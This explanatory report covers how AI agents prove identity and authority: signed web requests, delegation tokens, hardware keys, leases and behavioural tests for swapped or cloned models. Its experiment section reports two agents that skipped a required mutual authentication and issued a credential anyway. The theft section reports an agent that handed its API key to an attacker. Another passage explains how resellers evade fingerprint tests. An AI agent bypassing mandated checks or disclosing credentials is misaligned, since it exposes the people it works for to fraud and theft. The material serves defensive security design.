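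Narrowing each token does not limit total spending, either. Ten sub-agents with a limit of €10,000 each can together spend almost €100,000. Even a shared limit can be exceeded if two requests are checked against the remaining balance at the same moment and each is within it. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a design paper from the identity company ChainIT, therefore proposes reserving the amount against the budget in an indivisible step before authorising the payment.

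### Whether the request fits the grant

An agent can pass every check up to scope and still make a payment that its principal would have refused. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that may issue refunds up to a set amount. The payment system cannot determine from this permission whether a particular refund needs a manager's approval or falls in a period when the company has suspended refunds.

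The AgentBound framework puts a program between the agent and the service. The program checks each proposed action against the permissions delegated to the agent, the rules its owner has signed, and a description of what the action does on the target service, including whether it can be undone. The strictest result applies, so a manager's approval cannot authorize a payment that the permissions forbid. Agents that run for months can use a standing delegation, which lets them keep their authority but requires each run to follow the owner's current rules.

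For the invoice agent, the most useful rule would be to allow payments only to bank accounts on a list that the agent cannot edit. A false account number in the agent's notes would then have no effect. The bank can enforce the list if the manufacturer supplies it, but only the manufacturer can compare the invoice with the purchase order, so the two have to divide the checks. If an account is new, a person should decide whether to pay it. Blackburn and colleagues would have that person approve a hash of the exact transaction, including payer, payee, account and amount, so that any later change to the account voids the approval.

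Both designs come from people with a stake in them (ChainIT sells the platform that its paper describes), and both still need good rules. Kaul and colleagues say that AgentBound is not built to stop prompt injection, and a bad payment that no rule forbids still goes through.

### Signed requests on the public web

Unlike the bank and the manufacturer, which have a contract and could exchange keys in advance, most websites have no prior arrangement with the agents that visit them. They have long relied on lists of network addresses and on the User-Agent header, a line of text in which the visiting program gives its name and which anyone can copy.

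Web Bot Auth replaces the claim with a signature. Suppose the invoice agent fetches a proof of delivery from a carrier's website. It adds three headers to the request:

```
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.manufacturer.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@target-uri" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1791364800;expires=1791365100;keyid="...";nonce="...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:...:
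```

The first gives the address where the manufacturer publishes its agents' public keys. The second lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, how long the signature is valid, which key to use and a single-use number (the nonce). The third is the signature. The carrier's server fetches the list of keys from a fixed location at that address, picks the right key and verifies the signature. It can keep the list for later requests.

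According to Meunier and Major (2026), whose draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* defines the method, the signature proves only that somebody with a key published at that address signed the message. The carrier does not learn who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request, and the draft does not cover delegation. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary script can use an agent's identity, so the signature does not show that a language model is involved.

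The draft is still early in the standards process, and a working group adopted it only on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's history of the draft. Companies that filter web traffic have moved faster. AWS (2025) added support to its web firewall in November 2025 and lets verified agents through automatically, treating proof of identity as proof of good conduct. Akamai verifies the signature and leaves each customer to decide whether to allow, challenge or block the agent. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* names ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first agents in its "signed agent" category.

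*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that only ChatGPT agent signed its requests, while seven published stable names and network addresses. Google announced in May 2026 that some of its programs were starting to sign their requests. According to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, its agent signs only some requests.

Agents that declare themselves may also be at a disadvantage. In assessments of four online merchants, *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) found that sites stopped declared agents but did not stop a browser that an AI assistant operated with a person present. The browser result comes from one browser, one assistant and one person, so it is weak evidence about consumer agents in general. But if the pattern is common, developers have a reason not to sign.

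### Signed descriptions and payment schemes

Agents that deal directly with each other also need to know what the other agent does and how to reach it. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, each agent publishes an "agent card", a file with its name, provider, skills, network address and accepted login methods. The provider can sign the card. If a supplier's agent offers to discuss an unpaid invoice, the invoice agent's program can fetch the card and verify that the supplier signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The program must still authenticate whoever answers at the address, because the signature on a copied card is also valid.

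Signing a card is optional, so an agent that supports A2A may not have a signed card. The AI Agent Index found that six of 30 agents supported the protocol, and all six were enterprise platforms. South notes that A2A outlines how agents should authenticate but does not settle how one agent limits what another may do further down the chain.

Payment companies have built their own schemes. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 for purchases from online shops. It uses the same kind of signed web request as Web Bot Auth, and the shop looks up the keys in a directory of agents that Visa has approved. The signed data also shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and can help the shop recognise the customer. It is unclear how many shops check these signatures. The scheme is meant for shopping, so it would do little for an agent that pays suppliers by bank transfer.

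Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on what the customer asked for. As South describes it, the user signs an "intent mandate" with the general instruction and then a "cart mandate" for the specific purchase. For tasks approved in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate itself if the purchase meets the conditions exactly. The invoice agent would work this way, so its mandate would be only as reliable as the program that checks the conditions. KYAPay, which South also covers, puts verified identity and payment details into one token so that an agent can pay a service where its user has no account. For bank transfers, South recommends FAPI, a stricter profile of OAuth that requires a log of consent and tokens tied to a key. FAPI is older than these schemes and not specific to agents, so it is probably the best fit for the manufacturer's bank.

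### An experiment in which two agents skipped a check

All these schemes assume that the receiving side carries out the checks. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a language model is in charge of these checks.

They set up two organisations with two agents each, built with different software frameworks. Every agent had a decentralised identifier, a private key and signed credentials. The models called ordinary programs as tools to do the cryptography. But the order of the steps was specified only in the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model. The models had to decide when to ask for credentials, pass them to the right tool and judge whether to continue.

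The researchers tested three processes. In two of them, agents within one organisation authenticated each other and one then issued a credential to the other. In the third, agents from different organisations authenticated each other over A2A. The researchers name four OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the "mini" version of each, although they refer to five. With each model, they ran each internal process 100 times and the third process ten times, which makes 840 runs for four models. They set the models to vary their answers as little as possible.

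In one run, an agent failed to authenticate, and both agents agreed that proof from one side was enough. They then issued the credential, although the system prompt required proof from both. This was the only security-critical incident in the experiment.

Ordinary failures were much more common. GPT-4.1 completed the cross-organisation process and one of the two internal processes in nearly every run, but it often failed at the other internal process, even though the instructions for both internal processes were largely the same. Agents forgot data they had already received or waited for messages that would never come. Some misspelt or dropped fields when passing on a credential, which made its signature invalid. Looking up keys and running the tools took less than 1% of the total time, and calls to the models took nearly all the rest.

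One skipped check in 840 is too little to estimate a rate from, and the models are old by late 2026. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on their implementation and do not show that models can never run such procedures. However, nobody was attacking these agents. If that rate held, a company whose agents authenticate a thousand times a month would see about one skipped check a month. An attacker could also send messages written to persuade the model that a check is unnecessary.

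Ordinary code can enforce the rule every time, whereas using a better model would not solve this problem. The function that issues a credential or releases a payment should run only if the verification program has recorded a success for that session, and the model should be unable to write that record. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan a similar division, in which fixed code routes the credentials and the model decides when to start a conversation, whether to share a credential, and how to interpret claims written in plain language.

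### Lookalike names, replayed requests and agents posing as people

An attacker can register `rnanufacturer.example`, with "r" and "n" in place of "m", and obtain a genuine certificate for it. The signature, issuer and expiry time are all valid, but the name is not the manufacturer's. The bank avoids this by comparing the full identifier with the one in its contract, character by character. A model reading the name in an email might not notice the difference. Names without a domain are even weaker evidence of identity. South warns that open registration in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, lets anyone create a client with no link to an accountable person or company.

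A flaw in the verifier can let an attacker send requests in a manufacturer's name. Suppose a website stores all the public keys it has seen in one list, without recording which address each came from. An attacker first sends a request under his own address, and the site stores his key. He then signs a second request with that key but gives the manufacturer's address. The site finds the key in its list, verifies the signature and attributes the request to the manufacturer. The manufacturer cannot detect this or stop it by changing its keys, because the site never checks the manufacturer's key list. Meunier and Major therefore require verifiers to look up the address and the key as a pair.

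An attacker can replay an agent's signature without forging anything. The minimum Web Bot Auth signature covers only the website's name, so anyone who observes it can attach it to a different request to that site until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. This risk may be tolerable for reading public pages. For a payment, the agent should sign the method, the full address and a hash of the request's contents, include a nonce and let the signature expire within minutes. The bank should check that the nonce is new and record it in a single step. The first version of Chowdhury's prototype did not do this, so two identical requests could both succeed if they arrived while the server was still fetching the key. With a payment order, the supplier would have been paid twice.

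Agents that pose as people avoid identity checks. Six of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local networks. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared the headers that six web agents send and found traces that distinguished them from people's browsers. In 89% of its requests, for example, Browser Use broke the rules for the headers that describe where a request originated. Skyvern came closest to a human's browser, but the order of its headers varied unusually. A developer who reads the paper could remove such traces, so they help to spot careless agents but are poor evidence about agents built to avoid detection. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature does not show whether a request came from an agent or a person, because most requests from people are unsigned too. A service that needs to know whether a person is present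 has to ask for separate proof.

### The privacy objection

If a personal assistant signs every request with the same key, websites that compare their records can work out what its user reads, buys and worries about. South sees a deep tension here, because auditors need the same traceability that makes this profiling possible.

Meunier and Major answer that a key should stand for a company or a type of agent, never for an individual. A million people using the same assistant would then send requests under the same name. This works well for customers of large providers but badly for someone who runs an agent at home under their own domain. They also point out that signing is voluntary. But agents will in practice have to sign if many sites turn unsigned ones away, and South expects that signing could lead to a two-tier web in which identified agents have access and anonymous ones do not.

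Sometimes a site needs to know something about the user, such as whether she has a subscription. Chowdhury proposes giving each site a different pseudonym for her. A newspaper might know her as `u-81f` and a journal as `u-3c9`, so they cannot use these names to match their records. The token works only for the named operator, site and permission, so another company cannot use a stolen copy. But the identity provider that issues the pseudonyms can still link them. This helps with accountability, because a site with a serious complaint can ask the provider, but the user must trust the provider not to build a profile of her itself.

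Cryptography can reduce the need for that trust. With zero-knowledge proofs and anonymous credentials, an agent can prove, for example, that it has permission to read medical records without revealing which agent it is. South considers it a significant challenge to fit these techniques into existing standards and regulations.

The objection matters little for the invoice agent, because a bank has to know whose money it is moving. It matters much more for personal assistants, for which separate pseudonyms seem the most practical answer. Chowdhury's prototype, which checks signatures, delegation and payment together, added at most 0.65 milliseconds to a request, so speed is not the obstacle. But identity providers and websites would both have to adopt the scheme, and sites that profit from profiling visitors have little reason to.

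## Keeping copies from using an agent's identity

A clone that has the invoice agent's private key and tokens can pass the bank's checks, because none of those checks shows which process is using the key. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone can copy a container image, a saved model or an API key indefinitely, with no cryptographic difference between the copies. The manufacturer often cannot prevent copying, but it can try to ensure that a copy lacks something needed to authenticate.

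### What a thief can copy

| Part | What a copy gives the thief | Can the owner make it hard to copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The matching rules and the €10,000 limit | Hardly, since the model must read them as text and may repeat them |
| Memory files | Suppliers' names, bank accounts and past disputes | Only by restricting who can read them |
| API keys and bearer tokens | Everything the agent may do with them, until they expire or someone cancels them | No, but a token can be made useless without a separate key |
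| Private key in a file | The ability to sign as the agent | Yes, by generating the key inside a chip |
| Open model weights | The same model, on the thief's own computer | No, since anyone may download them |

The manufacturer rents its model, so a thief cannot take the weights from the manufacturer's servers, but he can rent the same model. With the agent's instructions and supplier notes, he can then build a clone and test forged invoices on it. The clone never contacts the bank, so the bank's checks cannot stop it, and the manufacturer could recognise it only from its outputs.

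### Reported thefts of agent credentials

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer and can control their email, calendar, browser and files. In early 2026 the security firm Hudson Rock documented a case in which an infostealer, malware that searches a computer for secrets, had copied one user's OpenClaw files. The copied files included the private key of the user's device, the agent's memory files and `soul.md`, which contains the agent's operating principles. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life* adds that the malware took a gateway token, which an attacker could use to send requests to the agent's gateway as if from the user's own software.

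A thief with these files has much of what he needs to clone the agent, and a key and token that might get the clone accepted. But according to The Hacker News (2026), Hudson Rock thought the malware may have been looking for ordinary secrets and found the rest by chance. The case shows that common malware can pick up an agent's identity, but not that criminals are trying to clone agents.

Some OpenClaw users exposed their credentials without any malware. TechTarget's *How to fix cybersecurity's agentic AI identity crisis* reports that researchers scanned installations reachable from the internet and found open administration pages, along with API keys and OAuth tokens in plain text. The main database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed around 1.5 million agent credentials to anyone who found a single key in the website's code, according to Fortune (2026). Wiz, the security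 company that found the hole, explains in *Hacking Moltbook* that an attacker could have posted and sent messages as any agent on the platform.

The best-documented loss happened at METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In March 2026, one of its researchers ran agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. A flaw in the app silently switched the login off, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, which the agent gave him. He also added his own login to the server. Over three weeks, he used about $600,000 worth of model access, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

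In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the stolen credentials spread through the agents' shared message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Keeping the API key away from the language model, as Kasselman and colleagues require, would have stopped METR's attacker from getting the key by asking for it, but someone with a login on the server could still have searched the disk.

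### Keeping the private key in a chip

A security chip can hold a key that no program on the server can read. Many servers have one, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The manufacturer would use it as follows:

1. The chip generates a key pair internally and releases only the public key.
2. The manufacturer's issuer uses the chip maker's certificate to verify that the private key is in a genuine chip, and signs a certificate for the public key.
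3. To make a payment, the agent's program sends the chip a hash of the request.
4. The chip signs the hash and returns the signature. It has no command that would export this private key.

The bank verifies the signature as before. If someone copies the whole disk to another server, the copy cannot sign anything. This is stronger than the usual SPIFFE setup described earlier, in which the agent's process keeps its private key in ordinary memory and the chip, if there is one, identifies only the machine.

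An intruder who controls the server cannot take the key from the chip, but he can use the chip to sign his own payment requests. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, point out that he can then send the signed requests from another computer. The chip is still worth having, because a copied key file works until somebody revokes it, whereas this intruder normally needs continued access to the server. Removing him ends the theft unless he has stockpiled signatures. On a rented virtual machine, the "chip" is often software, which the cloud provider can copy.

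Some credentials, such as the invoice agent's API key for the ordering system, cannot be moved into a chip because the service receiving them expects a plain string. Otsuka and colleagues describe "token vaults" for these credentials, which store the real key and give the agent only a reference to it. When the agent wants to look up an order, it sends the reference, and the vault either makes the call itself or returns a token that works only for that call. A thief who copies the agent's files gets only the reference, which is useless unless he can also access the vault as the agent.

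### Protected processors and remote attestation

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, which uses encrypted memory that even the server's administrator and operating system cannot read. If the invoice agent's program ran in one, malware elsewhere on the server could not copy the agent's key or directly make the program sign a payment.

The bank or the manufacturer's issuer may want proof that the program is really running there. Remote attestation provides it:

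1. The issuer sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old recording.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the program that it loaded into protected memory.
3. The program generates a key pair there. The processor signs the program's hash, the random number and the new public key, using an attestation key that the chip maker has certified.
4. The issuer checks the chip maker's certificate and the random number, compares the program's hash with the approved one, and confirms that the processor has current security updates.
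5. If all of this is in order, the issuer signs a certificate for the public key.

SPIRE usually relies on the operating system to identify the process making a request, so an intruder who controls the operating system can falsify the result. Here the evidence comes from the processor.

Remote attestation does not show that only one copy is running. A thief who copies the container image and starts it on another genuine protected processor gets the same program hash and a valid attestation. The issuer must therefore also check which machine is requesting a certificate and count the certificates it has already issued. Remote attestation also has the same gaps as SPIRE's check. It covers neither the rented model nor the supplier notes, and Zhou points out that an agent can acquire new tools and still pass.

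The method also assumes that the processor keeps protected data secret, but researchers have repeatedly published attacks that extract it. In some, a program on the same machine infers the data from small differences in timing or from traces that the processor leaves when it executes instructions ahead of time. In others, someone with physical access attaches a device between the processor and its memory. The most serious attacks recover the attestation key. With it, an attacker can sign a false statement that the approved program is running in protected memory, while running any program on an ordinary computer.

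Chip makers fix many of these flaws with updates, so step 4 includes the update check. Updates are less likely to help against someone who can open the server, and chip makers often exclude such physical attacks from their security guarantees. For the invoice agent, malware and stolen logins seem more likely threats than physical tampering. A protected processor is therefore a reasonable extra, provided that the bank's payment limits do not depend on it.

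### Tokens that work only with a key

Protecting the private key does little good if the agent also carries a bearer token. Two OAuth standards tie the token to the key.

In *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, Campbell, Bradley and colleagues use the encrypted connection to tie an access token to the agent's certificate. On most websites, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client (here, the agent) also presents one and proves that it has the matching private key. The manufacturer's login server puts a hash of the agent's certificate into the access token. When the agent connects to the bank, the bank compares that hash with the certificate used for the connection and refuses the token if they don't match.

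This is awkward if a proxy ends the agent's connection and opens a new one to the bank. Fett and colleagues define DPoP for cases in which the connection cannot carry the proof. The agent signs a small text for every request:

```
{
  "jti": "k7Qm...",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://api.bank.example/payments",
  "iat": "09:12:05",
  "ath": "hash of the access token",
  "nonce": "a value the bank recently sent"
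}
```

The `jti` field is a random identifier for this proof, `htm` and `htu` give the method and address of the request, and `iat` is when the agent created the proof, again shown as a clock time instead of the usual count of seconds. The agent attaches its public key and signature. The bank verifies the signature and confirms that the login server issued the token for this public key. It then checks that the other fields match the request and that the proof is recent.

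The proof does not cover the body of the request, which contains the payee and the amount. Fett and colleagues left it out to keep the method simple, and they rely on the encrypted connection to protect it. The manufacturer could add a hash of the body to the proof, which the standard allows.

An insider can also prepare proofs in advance. In an example from Fett and colleagues, a bank employee signs proofs with future dates on a bank computer and takes them home, where he can use them without the key and outside the bank's audit controls. The optional `nonce` prevents this because the employee cannot predict the value the server will require. Without a nonce, the hash of the token still limits the damage, because the proofs stop working when that token expires.

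Neither standard helps if the thief also has the private key. If METR's API key had been tied to a private key held in hardware, the attacker couldn't have used the API key on his own computer, but he could still have used it through the server he had broken into.

### How long a stolen token keeps working

Suppose the invoice agent still uses bearer tokens that last 15 minutes, and a thief with access to its server copies each new one. He can make four payments a minute. The manufacturer discovers him and cancels the agent's access, but the cancellation takes a minute to reach every server that issues tokens. In the last second of that minute, the thief copies a fresh token. Counting from the cancellation, he can make up to

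(15 + 1) minutes × 4 payments a minute = 64 payments.

At just under €10,000 each, these payments total almost €640,000. The limit would be 24 payments if the tokens lasted five minutes, and four if the bank itself learned of the cancellation within a minute and refused the tokens at once.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), an OpenID Foundation standard, defines messages that one organisation's systems send to another's, such as the bank's, when something about an account changes. A "session revoked" message tells the bank to stop accepting a session (a period of access that began with one login). A "credential change" message can report that the manufacturer has revoked a certificate, and identify the certificate by its issuer and serial number. The foundation approved CAEP and two other specifications as final, according to Help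 Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*.

CAEP can also help the manufacturer find a clone. The bank can send a "session presented" message for each session it sees in use, and the manufacturer can compare these sessions with the instances it is running. If a session matches none of them, the manufacturer should call the bank. However, the use cases in the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) cover revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer comply with policy. A bank could follow that profile without ever sending "session presented" messages, so the manufacturer should ask for them in the contract.

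All these figures count from when the manufacturer cancels access. At METR the attacker had three weeks before that, enough for about 121,000 payments at four a minute. METR says its staff were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages from large experiments. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests the provider had rejected for exceeding usage limits. Because the access was free, METR received no bill and could not set a spending limit on the key. It has since added spending alerts where possible and made its credentials expire sooner.

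The invoice agent has a similar weakness at month-end, when hundreds of extra payments look normal. A daily limit on payments to new accounts would help more than cutting the token's lifetime from fifteen minutes to five, because the limit works even if nobody has noticed the theft.

### Counters that reveal a second copy

The bank can look for signs that two copies are using one key. Suppose the invoice agent numbers its payment requests, signs each request together with its number, and has reached 41. A thief copies the server's disk and memory, including the agent's private key, which is kept in software. The original and the clone both number their next request 42. The bank accepts whichever arrives first and refuses the other, because each number must be higher than the last.

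This works only if both requests reach the same record. If the bank has two data centres that keep separate lists, and the original's request goes to one and the clone's to the other, each receives number 42 once and accepts it. Fett and colleagues mention the same difficulty with DPoP's random identifiers, which a service cannot always check for repeats when its servers share no records. Those identifiers would not reveal a clone even on a single server, because each copy picks its own random values and they practically never coincide. A service can use the identifiers to detect a thief who resends an old proof, and a counter to detect one who signs new requests.

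When a number is repeated, the bank should first check whether the agent simply received no reply and sent request 42 again. In that case the contents are identical, and the bank can return its first answer without paying twice. Otherwise, it should suspend the key and ask the manufacturer, because a repeated number does not show which copy is the original, and the thief may well have used it first.

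A clone can also act while the original is idle. If it sends messages numbered 42 to 60 overnight, the bank has no reason to suspect anything until the original sends its own message 42 in the morning. If the thief waits until the manufacturer has retired the agent and someone has forgotten to revoke its key, the original never sends the duplicate number that would alert the bank.

The agent should not keep the counter in an ordinary file, even if its program runs on a protected processor. Whoever controls the server can restart the program with yesterday's file, and the program will resume from yesterday's number. A counter in the security chip, which can only go up, avoids this.

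### A lease for one active instance

A lease prevents two instances from acting at once. Distributed databases have long used leases to stop two servers from changing the same record. For an invoice agent that should run as a single instance, the procedure could be:

1. An instance proves its identity to the manufacturer's lease server and asks for the lease. If no other instance has it, the server grants lease number 7 for 60 seconds, with a one-time renewal code.
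2. The instance sends the lease number, signed by the lease server, with every payment request. The payment gateway, a program that passes approved requests on to the bank, refuses an expired lease or any number below the highest it has seen.
3. Every 20 seconds the instance exchanges its renewal code for a new code and another 60 seconds.
4. If the instance stops renewing, the server waits for the lease to expire and then grants lease number 8 to a replacement.

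The lease number lets the gateway refuse requests from an instance that has been replaced. For example, if a server freezes for two minutes and then continues, the instance on it tries to resume its payment. By then a replacement has lease 8, so the gateway refuses the request because it carries an older lease number.

Engineers designed leases to handle crashes rather than theft, and a thief who copies an agent's private key can also copy its current renewal code. The original and the clone then both try to use that code. The first to do so gets a new code, and the second presents one that the server has already replaced. The server should then cancel the lease and alert a person. Like the counter, this check works only if the original is still running. A thief who shuts down the original after copying it can renew the lease undetected, unless the key was in a chip that the thief could not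 copy.

Leases also make the agent depend on the lease server. If it fails, payments stop within a minute. A second server would avoid that, but if the two lose contact, each might grant a lease. The usual solution is to run at least three servers and require a majority to agree, which is a lot to run for one invoice agent. A company that already runs such a system for its databases can reuse it. Otherwise, a key in a chip and a counter at the bank probably give more protection for the effort.

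### Replicas, moves and restored backups

The manufacturer's own routine work can produce every sign of cloning described so far. For example, if the fifty month-end replicas all start from the same saved state with the same key, the bank may receive number 42 fifty times. The solution is to give each replica a separate identity under the numbered paths described earlier, with its own series of numbers and a key that it generates on the machine where it runs. The bank can still apply one total spending limit to all of them.

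| Event | What the bank sees if all copies share one identity | What it sees if each instance has its own |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty replicas run at month-end | The same numbers again and again, from several servers | Fifty separate series |
| The agent moves to a new server | One key in use in two places, if the old instance is still finishing | The old identity stops and a new one starts |
| A technician restores a backup after a crash | Numbers that jump back from 60 to 42 | A new identity that starts at 1 |
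| A thief starts a clone | Any of these | A repeated number within one series, or an instance that the manufacturer never registered |

Backups should contain the instructions and the supplier notes but no private keys, counters or renewal codes, so that a restored instance has to register as a new one. A snapshot of a running virtual machine breaks this rule because it saves everything in memory, including any key the program keeps there. After starting from a snapshot, the program should discard its old keys and register again before it contacts the bank.

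A restored instance can also cause harm even when its identity is valid. For example, if the backup was made at noon and the agent crashed at three, its notes won't include the payments it made in between, and it may make them again. Before it resumes, it should compare its notes with the bank's list of payments.

For a planned move, the new instance first registers with its own key but cannot yet pay. The old instance finishes its open payments and stops. The manufacturer revokes the old identity and only then allows the new instance to pay. This matches the single promotion point in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* and means the two instances are never able to pay at the same time.

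Separate identities do not help against someone who is allowed to register instances. A dishonest administrator can register one more, and the bank will treat it as a legitimate replica. The register's limit of fifty instances offers little protection for most of the month, when the agent needs perhaps two, leaving 48 places free. The manufacturer should set the limit at two and require a second person's approval to raise it to fifty, only for the month-end run.

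## Recognising a swapped model or a copied agent from its behaviour

The bank's checks do not reveal when the provider has replaced a model under the same name or when a thief is running a clone privately. In both cases, the only evidence is what the model writes and what the agent does. A behavioural fingerprint is a pattern in this behaviour that lets a tester recognise a model or an agent.

Most research on fingerprints aims to catch resellers that charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined such resellers, which it calls "shadow APIs". *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45.8% of the 24 services in that study failed an identity check, and that one seller had replaced GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

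### Three questions and the access each needs

| Question | Who might ask it | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the expected model? | A company that buys model access from a reseller | Outputs from the suspect service and from the genuine model; some tests also need the genuine model's weights |
| Is this model derived from mine? | A developer who suspects that someone has altered and renamed their model | Outputs; token probabilities or weights make the answer more certain |
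| Is this the same configured agent? | A bank or supplier that suspects a clone | Outputs and actions of both agents on comparable tasks, which may still not settle it |

Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Many commercial services return only the finished text, without these probabilities. A tester who has the weights of both models can compare them directly, but *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) points out that this is practical only for models with public weights.

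For a closed model, the tester has to get genuine replies from the model's provider. Comparing replies can therefore expose a reseller that swaps the model, but not a provider that does so, because the "genuine" replies would come from the new model too. The manufacturer rents directly from the provider, so it would have to compare today's replies with those it saved when it approved the agent, which is a way of measuring drift.

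### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question of whether a service runs the expected model into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the genuine model and to the suspect service. Two replies to a prompt score a point for every position at which they have the same token. The tester then calculates

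D = (average score within the genuine replies) + (average score within the suspect replies) − 2 × (average score between the two groups).

If both groups come from one model, D is close to zero. To check whether D is larger than chance would explain, the tester can shuffle all the replies, split them into two new groups and recalculate D, repeating this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values reach the original one, the tester concludes that the two sources differ. A service that runs the model it claims to run will still fail this test about one time in twenty.

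With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected models altered by watermarking or quantisation (rounding the weights to save memory) at a median rate of 77.4%, though rounding to 16 bits was much harder to detect. It detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) more than half the time, even after one pass through 1,000 examples. It always detected a switch to a different model, except between some closely related Llama models, where it succeeded about 75% of the time.

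Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the published weights. Rounding the weights or mishandling a sampling setting is enough to make a service fail the test, so a failure does not prove fraud.

A successor from 2025, the rank-based uniformity test, needs a local copy of the genuine model. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the tester compares one reply from the service with about 100 from the local copy. If the models are the same, the service's reply is equally likely to take any rank among the local replies. *DiFR* also covers a stricter check for services that cooperate. If the tester knows the random seed the service used to choose its words, a local copy should produce almost exactly the same text.

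Both statistical tests struggle when a seller swaps only some of the requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this case by scoring each reply separately with a local copy of the claimed model:

z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation,

where the surprise of a token is −log of the probability that the claimed model gave it, added up over the reply. Honest differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together. The tester therefore first adjusts for the temperature, the setting that controls how much replies vary, so that the scores average about zero. Replies that still score above 3 may come from another model. The tester flags the service if it returns more of them than honest configurations usually do.

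When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, this method detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The two older tests detected no swaps after the researchers recalibrated them to tolerate the same honest settings, although this comparison covered only short replies. The method did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. With ordinary user settings, the method never detected this swap when it affected a tenth of requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when it affected a quarter.

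### Asking questions that separate models

LLMmap (2024) sends a service eight fixed questions and uses a trained classifier to identify the model version from the answers, as *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes. Wang and colleagues report that it distinguishes 42 versions. However, a dishonest seller can learn to recognise fixed questions and forward only those to the genuine model. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) trained a simple classifier that detected 98% of several common kinds of test question while mistaking only 1% of real user requests for tests.

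Asking the model for its name is even less reliable. In Tian's tests, DeepSeek gave its name as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and every substitute model gave the advertised model's name when its system prompt included an instruction to do so.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that look like ordinary requests, about numerical facts at the edge of the genuine model's knowledge. Most models give the same answers about famous facts, and a single model's answers about very obscure facts are inconsistent. For facts in between, a model often repeats one answer that other models don't give. A wrong answer is as useful as a correct one if the model repeats it reliably. For example, the model might always give 1887 as the opening year of a small railway station that opened in 1891.

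The tester collects such questions, asks the genuine model again to see how often it deviates from its own earlier answers, and sets an upper bound p₀ on that rate. If the suspect service deviates on k of n questions, the tester calculates

P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀,

and flags the service if the result is below 5%. With 100 questions and a bound of 10%, 16 deviating answers would be enough.

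On 16 commercial services, the method detected all 155 swaps to a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine one. When Fang and colleagues varied system prompts and other settings on five models, it detected all 60 swaps and raised no false alarms in 30 checks. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. The results are strong, but the false-alarm rate is uncertain because zero alarms in 16 checks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%, and zero in 30 with a rate of up to about 10%.

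An agent's choice of tools can also help identify its model. Wang and colleagues offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and record which one it picks. They repeat this 50 times in each of 20 situations and compare how often it picks each tool with the frequencies for the genuine model. The method distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models. Unlike the tests on wording, it works when a service returns only tool calls.

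### Why honest services fail these tests

Many resellers add their own system prompt to each customer's request, which changes the wording of the replies. When Wang and colleagues added such prompts to genuine models, the test by Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged 67% of them and the rank-based test 53%. The comparison of tool choices wrongly flagged 7%, because extra instructions rarely change which calendar tool a model picks.

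Long conversations cause both missed swaps and false alarms. Tian studied resellers that let the genuine model answer the first four turns and a cheaper one answer the rest. The cheaper model picked up the style of the earlier turns, so a text classifier detected it less often. Detection fell from 97% to 72% when a DeepSeek model replaced Claude Sonnet, and from 87% to 54% when the replacement was Claude Haiku, from the same maker as Sonnet. When Tian rewrote the earlier turns in the style of a third model, the replies shifted towards that model, which is good evidence that the cause is imitation of style.

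The invoice agent may show the same effect. Its model reads notes that an earlier model wrote, so a replacement could sound somewhat like its predecessor, although Tian tested conversations, not stored notes.

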